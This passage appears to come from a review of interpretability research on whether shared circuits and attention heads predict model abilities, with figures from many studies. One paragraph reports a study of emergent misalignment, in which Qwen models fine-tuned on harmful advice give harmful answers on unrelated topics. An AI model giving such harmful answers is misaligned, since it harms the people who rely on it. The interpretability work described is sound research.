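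This case is close to Kim's jade example. Two models can come from the same training procedure and both track shuffles, yet one model's good result on long series would not be a safe basis for predicting how the other would do. An evaluator who looked inside the models could make a better prediction, but only with a sufficiently detailed description of the mechanism. The description "combines neighboring shuffles in stages" fits both algorithms but omits the parity shortcut, which is the sign that a model may fail on long series.

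## The same components put to different uses

An evaluator who finds a familiar component in a new model can still misjudge what the model can do, because the model may use that component for something else. A name-mover head, for example, copies whatever word it attends to, which is useful in many tasks besides indirect object identification (IOI). Finding the head shows that the model can copy words, but not which of its skills depend on the head.

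### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists who scan people's brains face a similar problem. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, criticized reverse inference, the common practice of inferring a mental process from activity in a brain area that earlier studies linked to that process. In one of his examples, earlier studies had found that a region called the striatum was active when people received rewards. It was also active when people playing an economic game punished players who had failed to cooperate, and the researchers took this as a sign that punishing is rewarding. The conclusion would follow with certainty only if nothing except reward activated the striatum.

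To see how strong such inferences are, Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in Broca's area, a region associated with language. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). If the probability of language processing starts at 0.5, activity in the area raises it to 0.69, which is weak evidence by a common statistical convention. Inactivity is even weaker evidence. It lowers the probability only to 0.47, because the area was also inactive in most of the language comparisons.

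Selectivity also depended on the size of the region. Activity in a cube 4 mm wide was 4.5 times as common in language comparisons as in others, but for a cube 40 mm wide the ratio was 1.7. Poldrack therefore recommended using small regions and suggested that a network of several regions might be more selective than any one of them.

For neural networks, ablation gives better evidence than activity does, but it shows only that a component matters for the task the researchers tested. The component may matter just as much for other tasks. Inferring a skill from a component without testing the skill is a reverse inference, so an evaluator who does this needs to know how selective the component is for that skill.

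### From names to colored objects

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives an early, detailed example of one circuit serving two tasks. It compares IOI with a task about colored objects. Each prompt in the colored-objects task starts with a solved example, which indicates that the answer should be a color. The prompt then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them.

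The experiments used GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. On the color task, the model always answered with one of the three listed colors but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On IOI, it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on every prompt.

Using path patching, Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium handles the color task in three steps:

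1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the object in the question has occurred before.
2. "Content gatherer" heads bring information about that object to the end of the prompt.
3. Mover heads attend to the listed colors and copy one of them.

This closely resembles the IOI mechanism, except that the repeated word helps the mover heads find the color to copy, whereas in IOI it makes them ignore a name. Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The other seven were three inhibition heads and one negative mover head, found only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers, found only in the color circuit.

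When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, roughly chance. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

A component can be active on a task without helping, as the inhibition heads were on the color task. They attended to the color words but showed no preference for the wrong colors over the right one. Replacing their output with its value from another prompt slightly increased the right answer's lead. An evaluator who saw these heads attending to the colors might have concluded that they were helping.

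Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

These figures do not measure what GPT-2 Medium can do by itself, because the researchers had to know which colors were wrong to direct the heads to them. The result for the negative mover is unsurprising, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads' effect on the rest of the network is more informative. After the intervention, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colors, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads can evidently influence the mover heads in the color task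 as they do in IOI, even though the model does not normally make good use of this connection there.

GPT-2 Medium therefore has nearly all the parts it needs for the color task, uses many of them, and still fails half the time. An evaluator who relied on the shared heads and the model's IOI performance would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the color task.

The overlap was smaller for other tasks. A circuit for completing a range of years had 18 components, of which 3 also belonged to the IOI circuit and 4 to the color circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components, all mover heads, with both the IOI and color circuits. Because three of these four tasks rely on mover heads, finding those heads in a model seems to be weak evidence of which task it can do.

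### Important for a task but not specific to it

Two tasks might share components because they use the same algorithm, or because every task needs those components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by studying five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colors, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

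Patching every component separately is slow, so they used two faster approximations, EAP-IG and RelP. Both methods take the difference in a component's output between a clean and a corrupted prompt, and multiply it by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that output. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then removed each circuit and computed

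specificity gap = fall in accuracy on a task without its own circuit − average fall on that task without another task's circuit

For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. The paper measured this gap once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and again with individual MLP neurons.

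| Units | Scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

For most tasks, removing the task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But with circuits found by EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. An evaluator who knew only that a model depended on these components could not tell whether it was adding numbers or answering science questions.

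Some of this lack of specificity comes from treating a whole MLP block as one unit. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Each model has only 26 MLP blocks, and the circuit for a single example has room for about 23 components. Two such circuits made almost entirely of MLP blocks must therefore share most of them, even if the tasks are unrelated. Removing that many blocks probably also disables a model for nearly any task, which alone would make the gap small.

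However, the components found in only one of two tasks' circuits were mostly not specific to that task. Li and Subramani found that removing them usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the one whose circuit contained them. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when they removed its exclusive components, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the start of the text, which often means a head is doing little, and the other two attended to the relevant words in every task. These look like general-purpose components, though the researchers did not work out what the MLP blocks do.

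The scoring method also had a large effect. The two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A comparison that used a different method for each model could therefore find less overlap on one task than a single method finds between different tasks.

Smaller units were more selective, as Poldrack found for brain regions. Removing a task's own neurons generally hurt that task much more than removing another task's neurons. IOI was again an exception, since removing its neurons left accuracy unchanged. But fewer than 5% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belonged to the circuit for the task as a whole. In one Gemma model, Li and Subramani found that features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable directions, were about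 as specific as neurons and recurred only slightly more often.

The units that recur reliably are little help in identifying the task. The units that distinguish one task from another often don't recur between two examples of the same task in the same model, so they are unlikely to have clear counterparts in a different model. Li and Subramani did not test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks with several steps, and they suggest that larger models may have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct.

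### The same heads under two instructions

Removing a component shows how much a task depends on it, but not whether it does the same thing in each task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) investigated this by changing only the instruction in a prompt.

Each prompt states whether there is a connection from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C, where A, B and C stand for points with made-up names. The model is then asked either whether both steps of the path from A through B to C are present, or only whether A connects directly to C. If the path exists but the direct connection does not, the right answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, although both prompts contain the same facts.

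In each of five models, the researchers selected three attention heads at increasing depth, which they call H1, H2 and H3, and a later point in the residual stream. They measured the influence of one of these sites on another as follows:

1. Find the direction in which each site's activations differ between the two instructions, and measure positions along it in standard deviations.
2. Push the output of the earlier site two standard deviations along its direction, let the rest of the model run normally, and record the position of the later site.
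3. Do the same with a push in the opposite direction.
4. Subtract the second position from the first and divide by 4, the distance between the two pushes.

In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.011 under the path instruction to 0.024 under the direct instruction. Its influence on H2 went from −0.015 to 0.001. The changes are large in relative terms, but the effects are tiny. Pushing H1 by one standard deviation moved H3 by only about 0.01 standard deviations under the path instruction and 0.02 under the direct instruction.

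The size of the change also varied between models. The influences among the three heads form a list of numbers for each instruction, and the angle between the two lists measures how much their relative pattern changed, with zero meaning no change. The angle was 31° in Qwen3-14B, 13° in Llama-3.1-8B and 9° in Falcon-H1-7B, but only 0.5° in Gemma-2-9B. The angle does not measure changes in overall strength, however, and H2's influence on H3 in Gemma was greater under the direct instruction.

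In the next experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett changed the task without changing the prompt. They used two simpler instructions, one to report whether fact 1 (the connection from A to B) was present and one to do the same for fact 2 (the connection from B to C). They computed the average difference in activations between the two instructions, then gave Gemma and Qwen prompts that asked for fact 1 and added this difference to the activations at an early layer. They also tried the reverse.

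Both models switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. They kept the correct answer on all 512 prompts where the answers were the same. Random edits of the same size changed none of the answers.

The edit also changed which fact the heads responded to. The researchers measured a head's response to a fact as the average squared distance between its outputs with the fact absent and with it present. In Gemma, H3's response to fact 1 fell from 16.4 to 0.1, and its response to fact 2 rose from 0.2 to 16.7. In Qwen, the response to fact 1 fell from 63.4 to 2.1, and the response to fact 2 rose from 1.6 to 66.3. An evaluator who had studied H3 only under the first instruction would have described it as a detector for fact 1.

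However, the head was not solely responsible for the answer. Restoring H2 or H3 to its output before the edit reversed at most 1.6% of the shift in the model's preference. Many other heads had switched in the same way, so no single one was essential.

### Testing whether a head's output has the same effect

A head could respond to a different fact and still pass on its information in the same way. To test this, Mohapatra and Bassett built what they call response maps, which predict how H3's output changes when H2's does.

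For one prompt, they pushed H2's output along two directions and recorded the resulting changes in H2 and H3. From these they computed a matrix that predicts the change in H3 from a change in H2, once without the early edit and once with it. They then replaced H2's output with its value from a run in which one of the facts was different, and tried to predict the effect on H3. If H2 affects H3 in the same way in both conditions, the average of the two matrices should predict about as well as the matrix for the current condition.

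As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that raising H2 by 1 raises H3 by 0.5 before the edit but only by 0.1 after it. The average map then predicts a rise of 0.3 for the same change. If H2 rises by 2 after the edit, the matching map correctly predicts a rise of 0.2 in H3, while the average map predicts 0.6.

| Model | Error with the matching map | Error with the average map | Error if H3 is predicted not to change |
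|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0075 | 0.0161 | 0.0408 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.1000 | 0.1052 | 0.1240 |

The matching map reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. This suggests that H2's effect on H3 depends on the task in Gemma, but the Qwen result is weak evidence either way because even the matching map predicts Qwen poorly. Compared with predicting no change, it removes 82% of the error in Gemma and 19% in Qwen. A map built from two directions predicts nothing for changes that lie outside them, and it cannot capture a response that is far from linear.

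Each map is also specific to one prompt. The researchers had to push H2 and measure H3 on each prompt before they could make a prediction for it, so they have not shown that a map would work on a new graph or instruction. An evaluator would need it to do so in order to predict how a model will behave on untested questions.

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks and asked whether two connections were both present. One connection was always absent at first, and the researchers applied a push to H2 that represented adding it. They used an identical push whether the other connection was present or absent, but adding the missing connection could change the correct answer only if the other was present. H3's squared response was larger when the other connection was present than when it was absent, by a factor of 1.40 in Gemma and 1.53 in Qwen.

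Since the push was identical, the difference must come from the state of the rest of the network. After an adjustment for random pushes, the effect held for both connections in Qwen but for only one of the two in Gemma.

### A component's operation and its role

A good reply to all of this is that H3 in Gemma may have done the same job throughout, which is to pick up whichever fact the instruction asks about. It responded to fact 1 before the edit and to fact 2 after it, but it responded to the *requested* fact about equally strongly both times (16.4 and 16.7).

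The reply depends on distinguishing a component's operation from its role. The operation is what the component does with its input, such as copying the word it attends to. The role is what the operation contributes to a particular task, which depends on where the input comes from and which later components use the output. Mover heads in GPT-2 Medium copy names in one task and colors in another, so their operation stays the same while their role changes. Two models could likewise share an operation but use it for different things.

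A head's parameters are the same in every task, so in a strict sense its operation never changes. Saying that it stays the same is useful only if a short description covers what the head does across tasks. "Copies the word it attends to" is such a description, and researchers can use it to predict what the head will do in a new task, which they couldn't do with a list of different behaviors for each task.

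It is sometimes unclear whether a component has several functions or one general function. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes words related to cities when the task is to name a country's capital, and words related to companies when the task is to name a product's producer. The head could be said to have two functions, or the single function of indicating what kind of answer is required. The second description would be better supported if it correctly predicted the head's output on a third task. The head does behave consistently within a task, promoting the same words about cities whether the prompt gives an instruction or a set of examples.

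Components that look specialized sometimes share a general operation. Language models tend to favor words that have already occurred in the prompt, even irrelevant ones. Earlier work had found that different sets of attention heads produce this tendency for different kinds of question. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) confirms that the sets differ but reports that they repeatedly include a core that works across kinds of question. The kind of question mainly adjusts the core's effect. Comparing only which heads belong to each set would have hidden what the sets share.

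Labels for heads can also mislead in the other direction, because they usually come from one kind of input. Xu found that five heads in Pythia 1B were responsible for most of its success at completing a range of years. By the usual tests, one of the five is an induction head, and another attends mainly to the first token of the text. Yet the model's strongest induction head was not among the five. To avoid relying on labels from other kinds of input, Bayat Makou and colleagues classified heads using inputs from their own copying task, but 13 to 23% of the labels still changed when they drew a new sample of prompts.

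Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may be a strength of these models as well as an obstacle to interpreting them. A model that can apply the same retrieval operation in many contexts may handle tasks it has never seen. On this view, finding a general operation is some evidence that the model has a wide range of skills.

This is plausible, but the evidence for any one skill remains weak. GPT-2 Medium can copy words and suppress competing ones, but it still gets half of the color questions wrong because its inhibition heads don't single out the wrong colors. Finding the copying operation in two models is useful evidence that both can copy a word from the prompt. To infer that both can answer questions about colored objects, an evaluator also has to show that the right information reaches the heads and that later components use their output.

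### Do roles differ between models?

The experiments on reuse mostly compare tasks within one model, so they show that a component's role can vary but don't measure how much the role of a given kind of component differs between models. If mover heads served the same tasks in every model, an evaluator comparing two models that have them could at least rule out that difference.

There is some evidence that the same component can play different roles in different models. Negative mover heads in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium lower the score of the name they attend to. In GPT-2 Small they attend to the correct name and so work against the correct answer. Merullo and colleagues found that the one in GPT-2 Medium attends to the repeated name instead, which makes it the most important head for getting the answer right.

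Model size may also affect how much tasks share components. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in IOI with the top ten for the color task. In GPT-2 Large, the two lists shared five heads. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, they shared none, although four of the ten IOI heads still acted as mover heads on the color task. Larger networks have more heads that can perform the same operation, so different tasks may use different ones. This part of the study was preliminary and covered only the last step of each circuit.

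Xu's experiments allow a more direct comparison, because Xu removed the previous-token heads from three models and tested all three on the same tasks. The table shows how each model's accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Completing a range of years | 0 | −0.2 | −6 |
| Naming a person's city | −6 | −32 | −38 |

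Only the range-of-years task depends on these heads to a similar degree in all three models, and the effect there is small. In OLMoE, removing them also lowered the score by 58 points on continuing a series such as the days of the week. The same heads therefore support one task strongly and seem to interfere with another. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models generally build their solutions on previous-token heads, but OLMoE is the only such model in the study, and OLMo depends on these heads almost as much for the task about cities.

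The table is better evidence that roles differ than of how much they differ. Xu selected every head above a threshold, so the number removed may have differed between models, and backups may have hidden some of the effects.

Exchanging the outputs of corresponding heads between two models would test the heads' roles more directly. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) did this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* with three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a tendency rather than a skill, but the method could apply to either.

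For each version, the researchers looked for heads that moved the original model's activations toward those typical of harmful answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model lowered the rate of harmful answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports version. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

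They then took the outputs of the three shared heads from one version and inserted them into another. They measured how strongly the receiving version preferred a harmful answer to a harmless one, and computed

recovery = (preference with the donor's heads − preference with the original model's heads) / (normal preference − preference with the original model's heads)

A recovery of 1 means that the donor's heads have the same effect on preference as the receiving version's own. Head outputs from the medical version recovered 0.59 of the effect in the financial version and 0.83 in the sports version. The other four exchanges recovered between 0.98 and 1.19. The heads were therefore largely interchangeable, though apparently weaker in the medical version.

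This is fairly good evidence that the three heads play a similar role in all three versions, but the test used only nine prompts, and the medical version had written all of the answers. More importantly, this is an easy case. All three versions began as the same model, so a head in one has an obvious counterpart in the others, and their activations have nearly the same meaning.

Separately trained models have neither advantage. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) addresses the first problem by comparing heads from different training runs by which tokens they attend to, since attention weights are directly comparable between runs. This could help pair up heads, but two heads that attend to the same tokens may still write different information, and later components may use it differently. To exchange the heads' outputs as Haseeb and Tahir did, researchers would also need a suitably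 restricted translation between the two models' activations.

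## Models with the same circuit and different levels of performance

Two models can use the same mechanism and still differ in how often they get the right answer. Suppose both do long calculations by the same 20-step method, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and the other 95%, the first will answer about 82% of questions correctly (0.99²⁰) and the second about 36% (0.95²⁰). *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) applies similar reasoning to arithmetic in language models, where errors should compound as the numbers get longer.

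If two models use the same method, they have the same kind of ability, but we can't tell how much of it each model has, because a description of the method does not include the error rate at each step.

### One circuit in four related models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) give an early controlled example in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which facts in a text belong to which thing. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects would succeed 14% of the time. The model can't find the answer by looking for "Box F" in the list and copying the next word, because the list names each object before its box.

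The researchers compared Llama-7B, an open model from 2023, with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B had further training on conversations with users. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were both trained on arithmetic problems. Goat used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and FLoat did not. The arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 0.66 to 0.82, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to boxes.

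Using path patching, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. (They counted a head more than once if it acts at several places in the text.) With all the MLP blocks still running, the circuit works in four steps:

1. Five structure readers act where the list mentions the box in question, and collect information about that part of the list.
2. Twenty position detectors act at the box's label in the last sentence, and use this information to represent where in the list the right object is.
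3. Seven position transmitters carry the position to the end of the prompt.
4. Forty value fetchers use the position to attend to the right object, and copy it to the output.

To test what the heads carry, the researchers patched their outputs from one prompt into another, using prompts for which different hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose the first prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross, and ends with a question about the contents of the first box. The second lists a book, a cup and a computer in boxes with other labels, and ends with a question about the third. The researchers then patch the heads' outputs from the second prompt into the first. If the heads carry the object itself, the model should answer "computer". If they carry its position, the model should answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt.

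All 40 value fetchers carried the object, and 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters carried its position. The structure readers showed no clear function in these tests, so the researchers named them for where they attend. The same heads had the same functions in the three fine-tuned models.

The researchers then tested each circuit alone, replacing the output of every other head with its average. They also searched for a circuit in Goat-7B and found one with 175 heads.

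| Model | Further training | Full model | Llama's 72-head circuit alone | Goat's 175-head circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Each accuracy comes from 500 prompts, so differences of one or two points mean little. Llama's circuit accounts for at least 88% of the full model's accuracy in all four cases, while random circuits of the same size score close to zero, so the circuit is clearly present in every model. But an evaluator who knew only that the circuit was present could not have predicted that Goat would score 0.82 and Vicuna 0.67.

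### Tracing the gap to a step in the circuit

To explain the performance gap, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which keeps the prompt the same and moves an activation from one model to another. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses the same design to compare a base model with a specialized version of it.

Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B on the box task and replaced the outputs of one group of heads with Goat-7B's outputs for the same prompt. Replacing the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama to Goat's level, and replacing the position transmitters' outputs recovered a substantial part of the gain. The results with FLoat-7B were similar. They conclude that fine-tuning kept the mechanism and improved how the model handles positional information.

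The result for the value fetchers doesn't show where the improvement arises. These heads act last, so their output reflects everything that happened earlier, including whether they attended to the right object. An improvement at any earlier stage would affect that output. The result for the position transmitters is better evidence, because these heads mostly carry the object's position and act before the model fetches the object. At least some of the improvement must already exist at that stage.

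Much of Goat's advantage may also come from less interference by heads outside the shared circuit, which a comparison of the circuit alone would miss. Llama-7B scores 0.77 when only the 175 heads in Goat's circuit work normally (last column of the table), well above the 0.66 it scores with all its heads. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads work against the right answer, as negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. When both models are limited to the circuit's heads, the gap between them shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04.

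The size of a circuit also doesn't measure how much of the mechanism a model has. Path patching ranks heads but gives no cutoff, so the researchers chose to start with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in Goat, then removed those that contributed little. Some of the difference between the final counts, 72 in Llama and 175 in Goat, comes from the choice of starting numbers.

Still, the shared circuit was useful for explaining the difference in scores. It gave the researchers a short list of activations to exchange, and the exchanges showed where in Llama an intervention would improve its answers, which could not have been learned from the scores alone.

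This depended on the models' common ancestor, as did Haseeb and Tahir's exchanges between fine-tuned versions of Qwen. Related models are also more likely to share a circuit, so finding one in Llama and three of its descendants is much weaker evidence of universality than finding it in four unrelated models.

Even when two models are related, patching activations from one into the other creates a hybrid that nobody trained, and it may behave unlike either model. In one experiment from *Represented but misread* (2026), patching activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored −0.04. Llama with Goat's value fetchers didn't overshoot in this way, which is somewhat reassuring.

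The circuit may also describe only part of how models track entities. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how retrieval by position fails as a prompt lists more groups of entities, and proposes two other mechanisms. One finds the group containing the entity in the question, and the other uses a pointer from the answer to itself. Two models that do equally well with seven boxes could therefore differ on longer lists.

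### Sharper features and better answers

Fine-tuning can make a shared feature cleaner without the cleaner feature directly causing better answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model treats June as 6, adds 4, and represents the numbers as points on circles, much as the small networks for clock arithmetic do. It was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy over all sums up to 96 was only 36.3%.

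Ordinary fine-tuning on sums up to 24 raised this to 71.9%. It also brought the model's activations closer to ideal circles. The share of variance explained by the ideal circles rose by an average of 0.23 for the circles the model uses to represent the sum and about 0.04 for other circles.

Todd and colleagues then copied the fine-tuned model's positions on the circles into the original model and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying the same number of random directions had the same negligible effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain from fine-tuning. The main experiment copied positions only on the circles for the two numbers being added, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from the circles for their sum.

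The circles did have some bearing on accuracy, however. When the researchers trained the model only to make its circles more regular, with no feedback on its answers, accuracy reached 73.3%. This training evidently changed more than the circles. Prakash and colleagues' swap may have succeeded partly because it replaced the whole output of many heads, which could carry other improvements besides better positional information.

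A second task shows why the clarity of a feature is a poor basis for ranking models. The model predicts where lines break in text wrapped to a fixed width. It represents its count of the characters as a position along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to an ideal helix | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 0.73 | 4.6 |
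| Trained only to improve the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Both trained versions have a cleaner helix and make smaller errors than the original. But the version with by far the cleanest helix is less accurate than the one trained on the task.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Induction heads occur in nearly every language model, so finding them in two models can't show which is better at in-context learning (picking up a task from the prompt without any change to the model's parameters). An evaluator would have to measure how strong the heads are in each model and how much the model depends on them.

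*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* first argued that induction heads drive in-context learning. It measured this skill by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure can be misleading, because damage to a model can increase it. In small models without MLP blocks, removing most other heads appeared to improve in-context learning. The proposed explanation is that the damaged models predicted worse without context, so context could help them more.

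Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared this measure with few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing ten solved examples. They also compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Adding these outputs to a model's activations can make it do the task without useful examples.

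They gave every head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, two scores:

- The induction score is the share of attention that a head gives to the token an induction head should attend to, when the prompt is a random sequence repeated once.
- The function-vector score starts from a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers. The researchers replace the head's output with its average over correct prompts for the task, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

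In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the rest, the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, since function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many of the best induction heads therefore removes some function-vector heads too.

To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, this lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads did much more damage, and the difference grew with model size. On the older measure, however, induction heads mattered more in models with at least 345 million parameters. The heads an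 evaluator should look for therefore depend on which of the two skills they are comparing.

Neither score reflected these differences well. Induction scores were similar across model sizes, and function-vector scores had no clear trend, even though the larger models depended more on function-vector heads. Pythia 1B and 1.4B had much higher maximum function-vector scores than the other models, while Llama 2 7B had very low ones. Yin and Steinhardt suggest head width may explain the high scores, and architecture may explain the low ones.

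Average induction scores also differ between model families. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) found the highest average in Mistral and the lowest in Qwen, with Llama and Gemma in between. Ranking the four models' skill by these averages would require evidence that a given score contributes equally to performance in each.

There is evidence that models with the same kinds of attention heads can depend on them to different degrees. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three models trained on the same text. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, the second grew during training as the researchers periodically duplicated some of its layers, and the third applied one block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance,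 and induction heads mattered more for the older measure. But when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary one. At the end of training, the looped model's top induction scores were close to the ordinary model's, so the scores alone would not have revealed its greater dependence on these heads.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by adding short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training data of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They kept total compute fixed. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and there were slightly more of them, but performance hardly changed. The best averages on standard benchmarks were 22.5 and 23.9 with the added sequences, and 22.7 and 23.6 without them.

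Sabry and Belz conclude that producing a mechanism in a model does not necessarily make the model depend on it. Their null result is convincing for the smaller models but less so for the largest, where stronger induction and better performance went together. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the earliest and highest peaks in induction score and also did best on simple tasks learned from examples.

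The strongest induction heads scored close to 1 in the two smaller model sizes and below 0.5 in the largest, even though the largest had the highest benchmark average. The researchers suggest that the largest model may have spread the same work over more heads, because it has more heads per layer. If so, ranking models by their strongest head would place the largest model too low.

### Counting retrieval heads

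Retrieval heads copy needed information from much earlier in a long text. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models that were nearly identical except that some split their attention parameters among many narrow heads and others among a few wide ones. The table gives averages over three training runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter models. The number of eligible heads was calculated from the reported percentages and the models' designs.

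| Width of each head | Eligible heads | Retrieval heads | Share that are retrieval heads | Long-text retrieval score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

Ranking the designs by their number of retrieval heads would put the best one last, while ranking them by the share of eligible heads that are retrieval heads gives the same order as their scores. However, with only three designs, it is easy to find a measure that fits the scores afterwards. Scores also varied a good deal between runs of the same design, though the design with the widest heads again scored highest in 3-billion-parameter models (50.9, compared with 35.9 and 36.7).

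Most of the advantage may arise outside the heads. Tokui and colleagues repeated the final training on long texts with the attention parameters frozen. The models with the widest heads still gained 7.4 points, while those with the narrowest gained nothing. Unfreezing the attention parameters added about 2 points for every design. Wider heads apparently let other parts of the network adapt better to long texts, and counting retrieval heads would not measure this effect.

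Counts of retrieval heads also depend on how the heads are detected. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found 42 in Llama 2 7B, 47 in Llama 3.1 8B, 59 in Qwen2.5 7B and 87 in OLMo 2 7B. OLMo's count ranged from 81 to 95 depending on the length of the test texts, and two detection methods applied to Qwen agreed on only 22% of the heads that either one selected. Even so, disabling all 87 heads in OLMo reduced its accuracy at finding a hidden passphrase from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect.

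Bayram also disabled part of the position information that retrieval heads use, and recall fell in all five models tested when the intervention covered enough of the heads. But he declines to compare the size of the drop across models, because it depends on how many of each model's retrieval heads the detector finds. The experiment still supports a claim about the kind of mechanism these models share.

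### Comparing a model with itself

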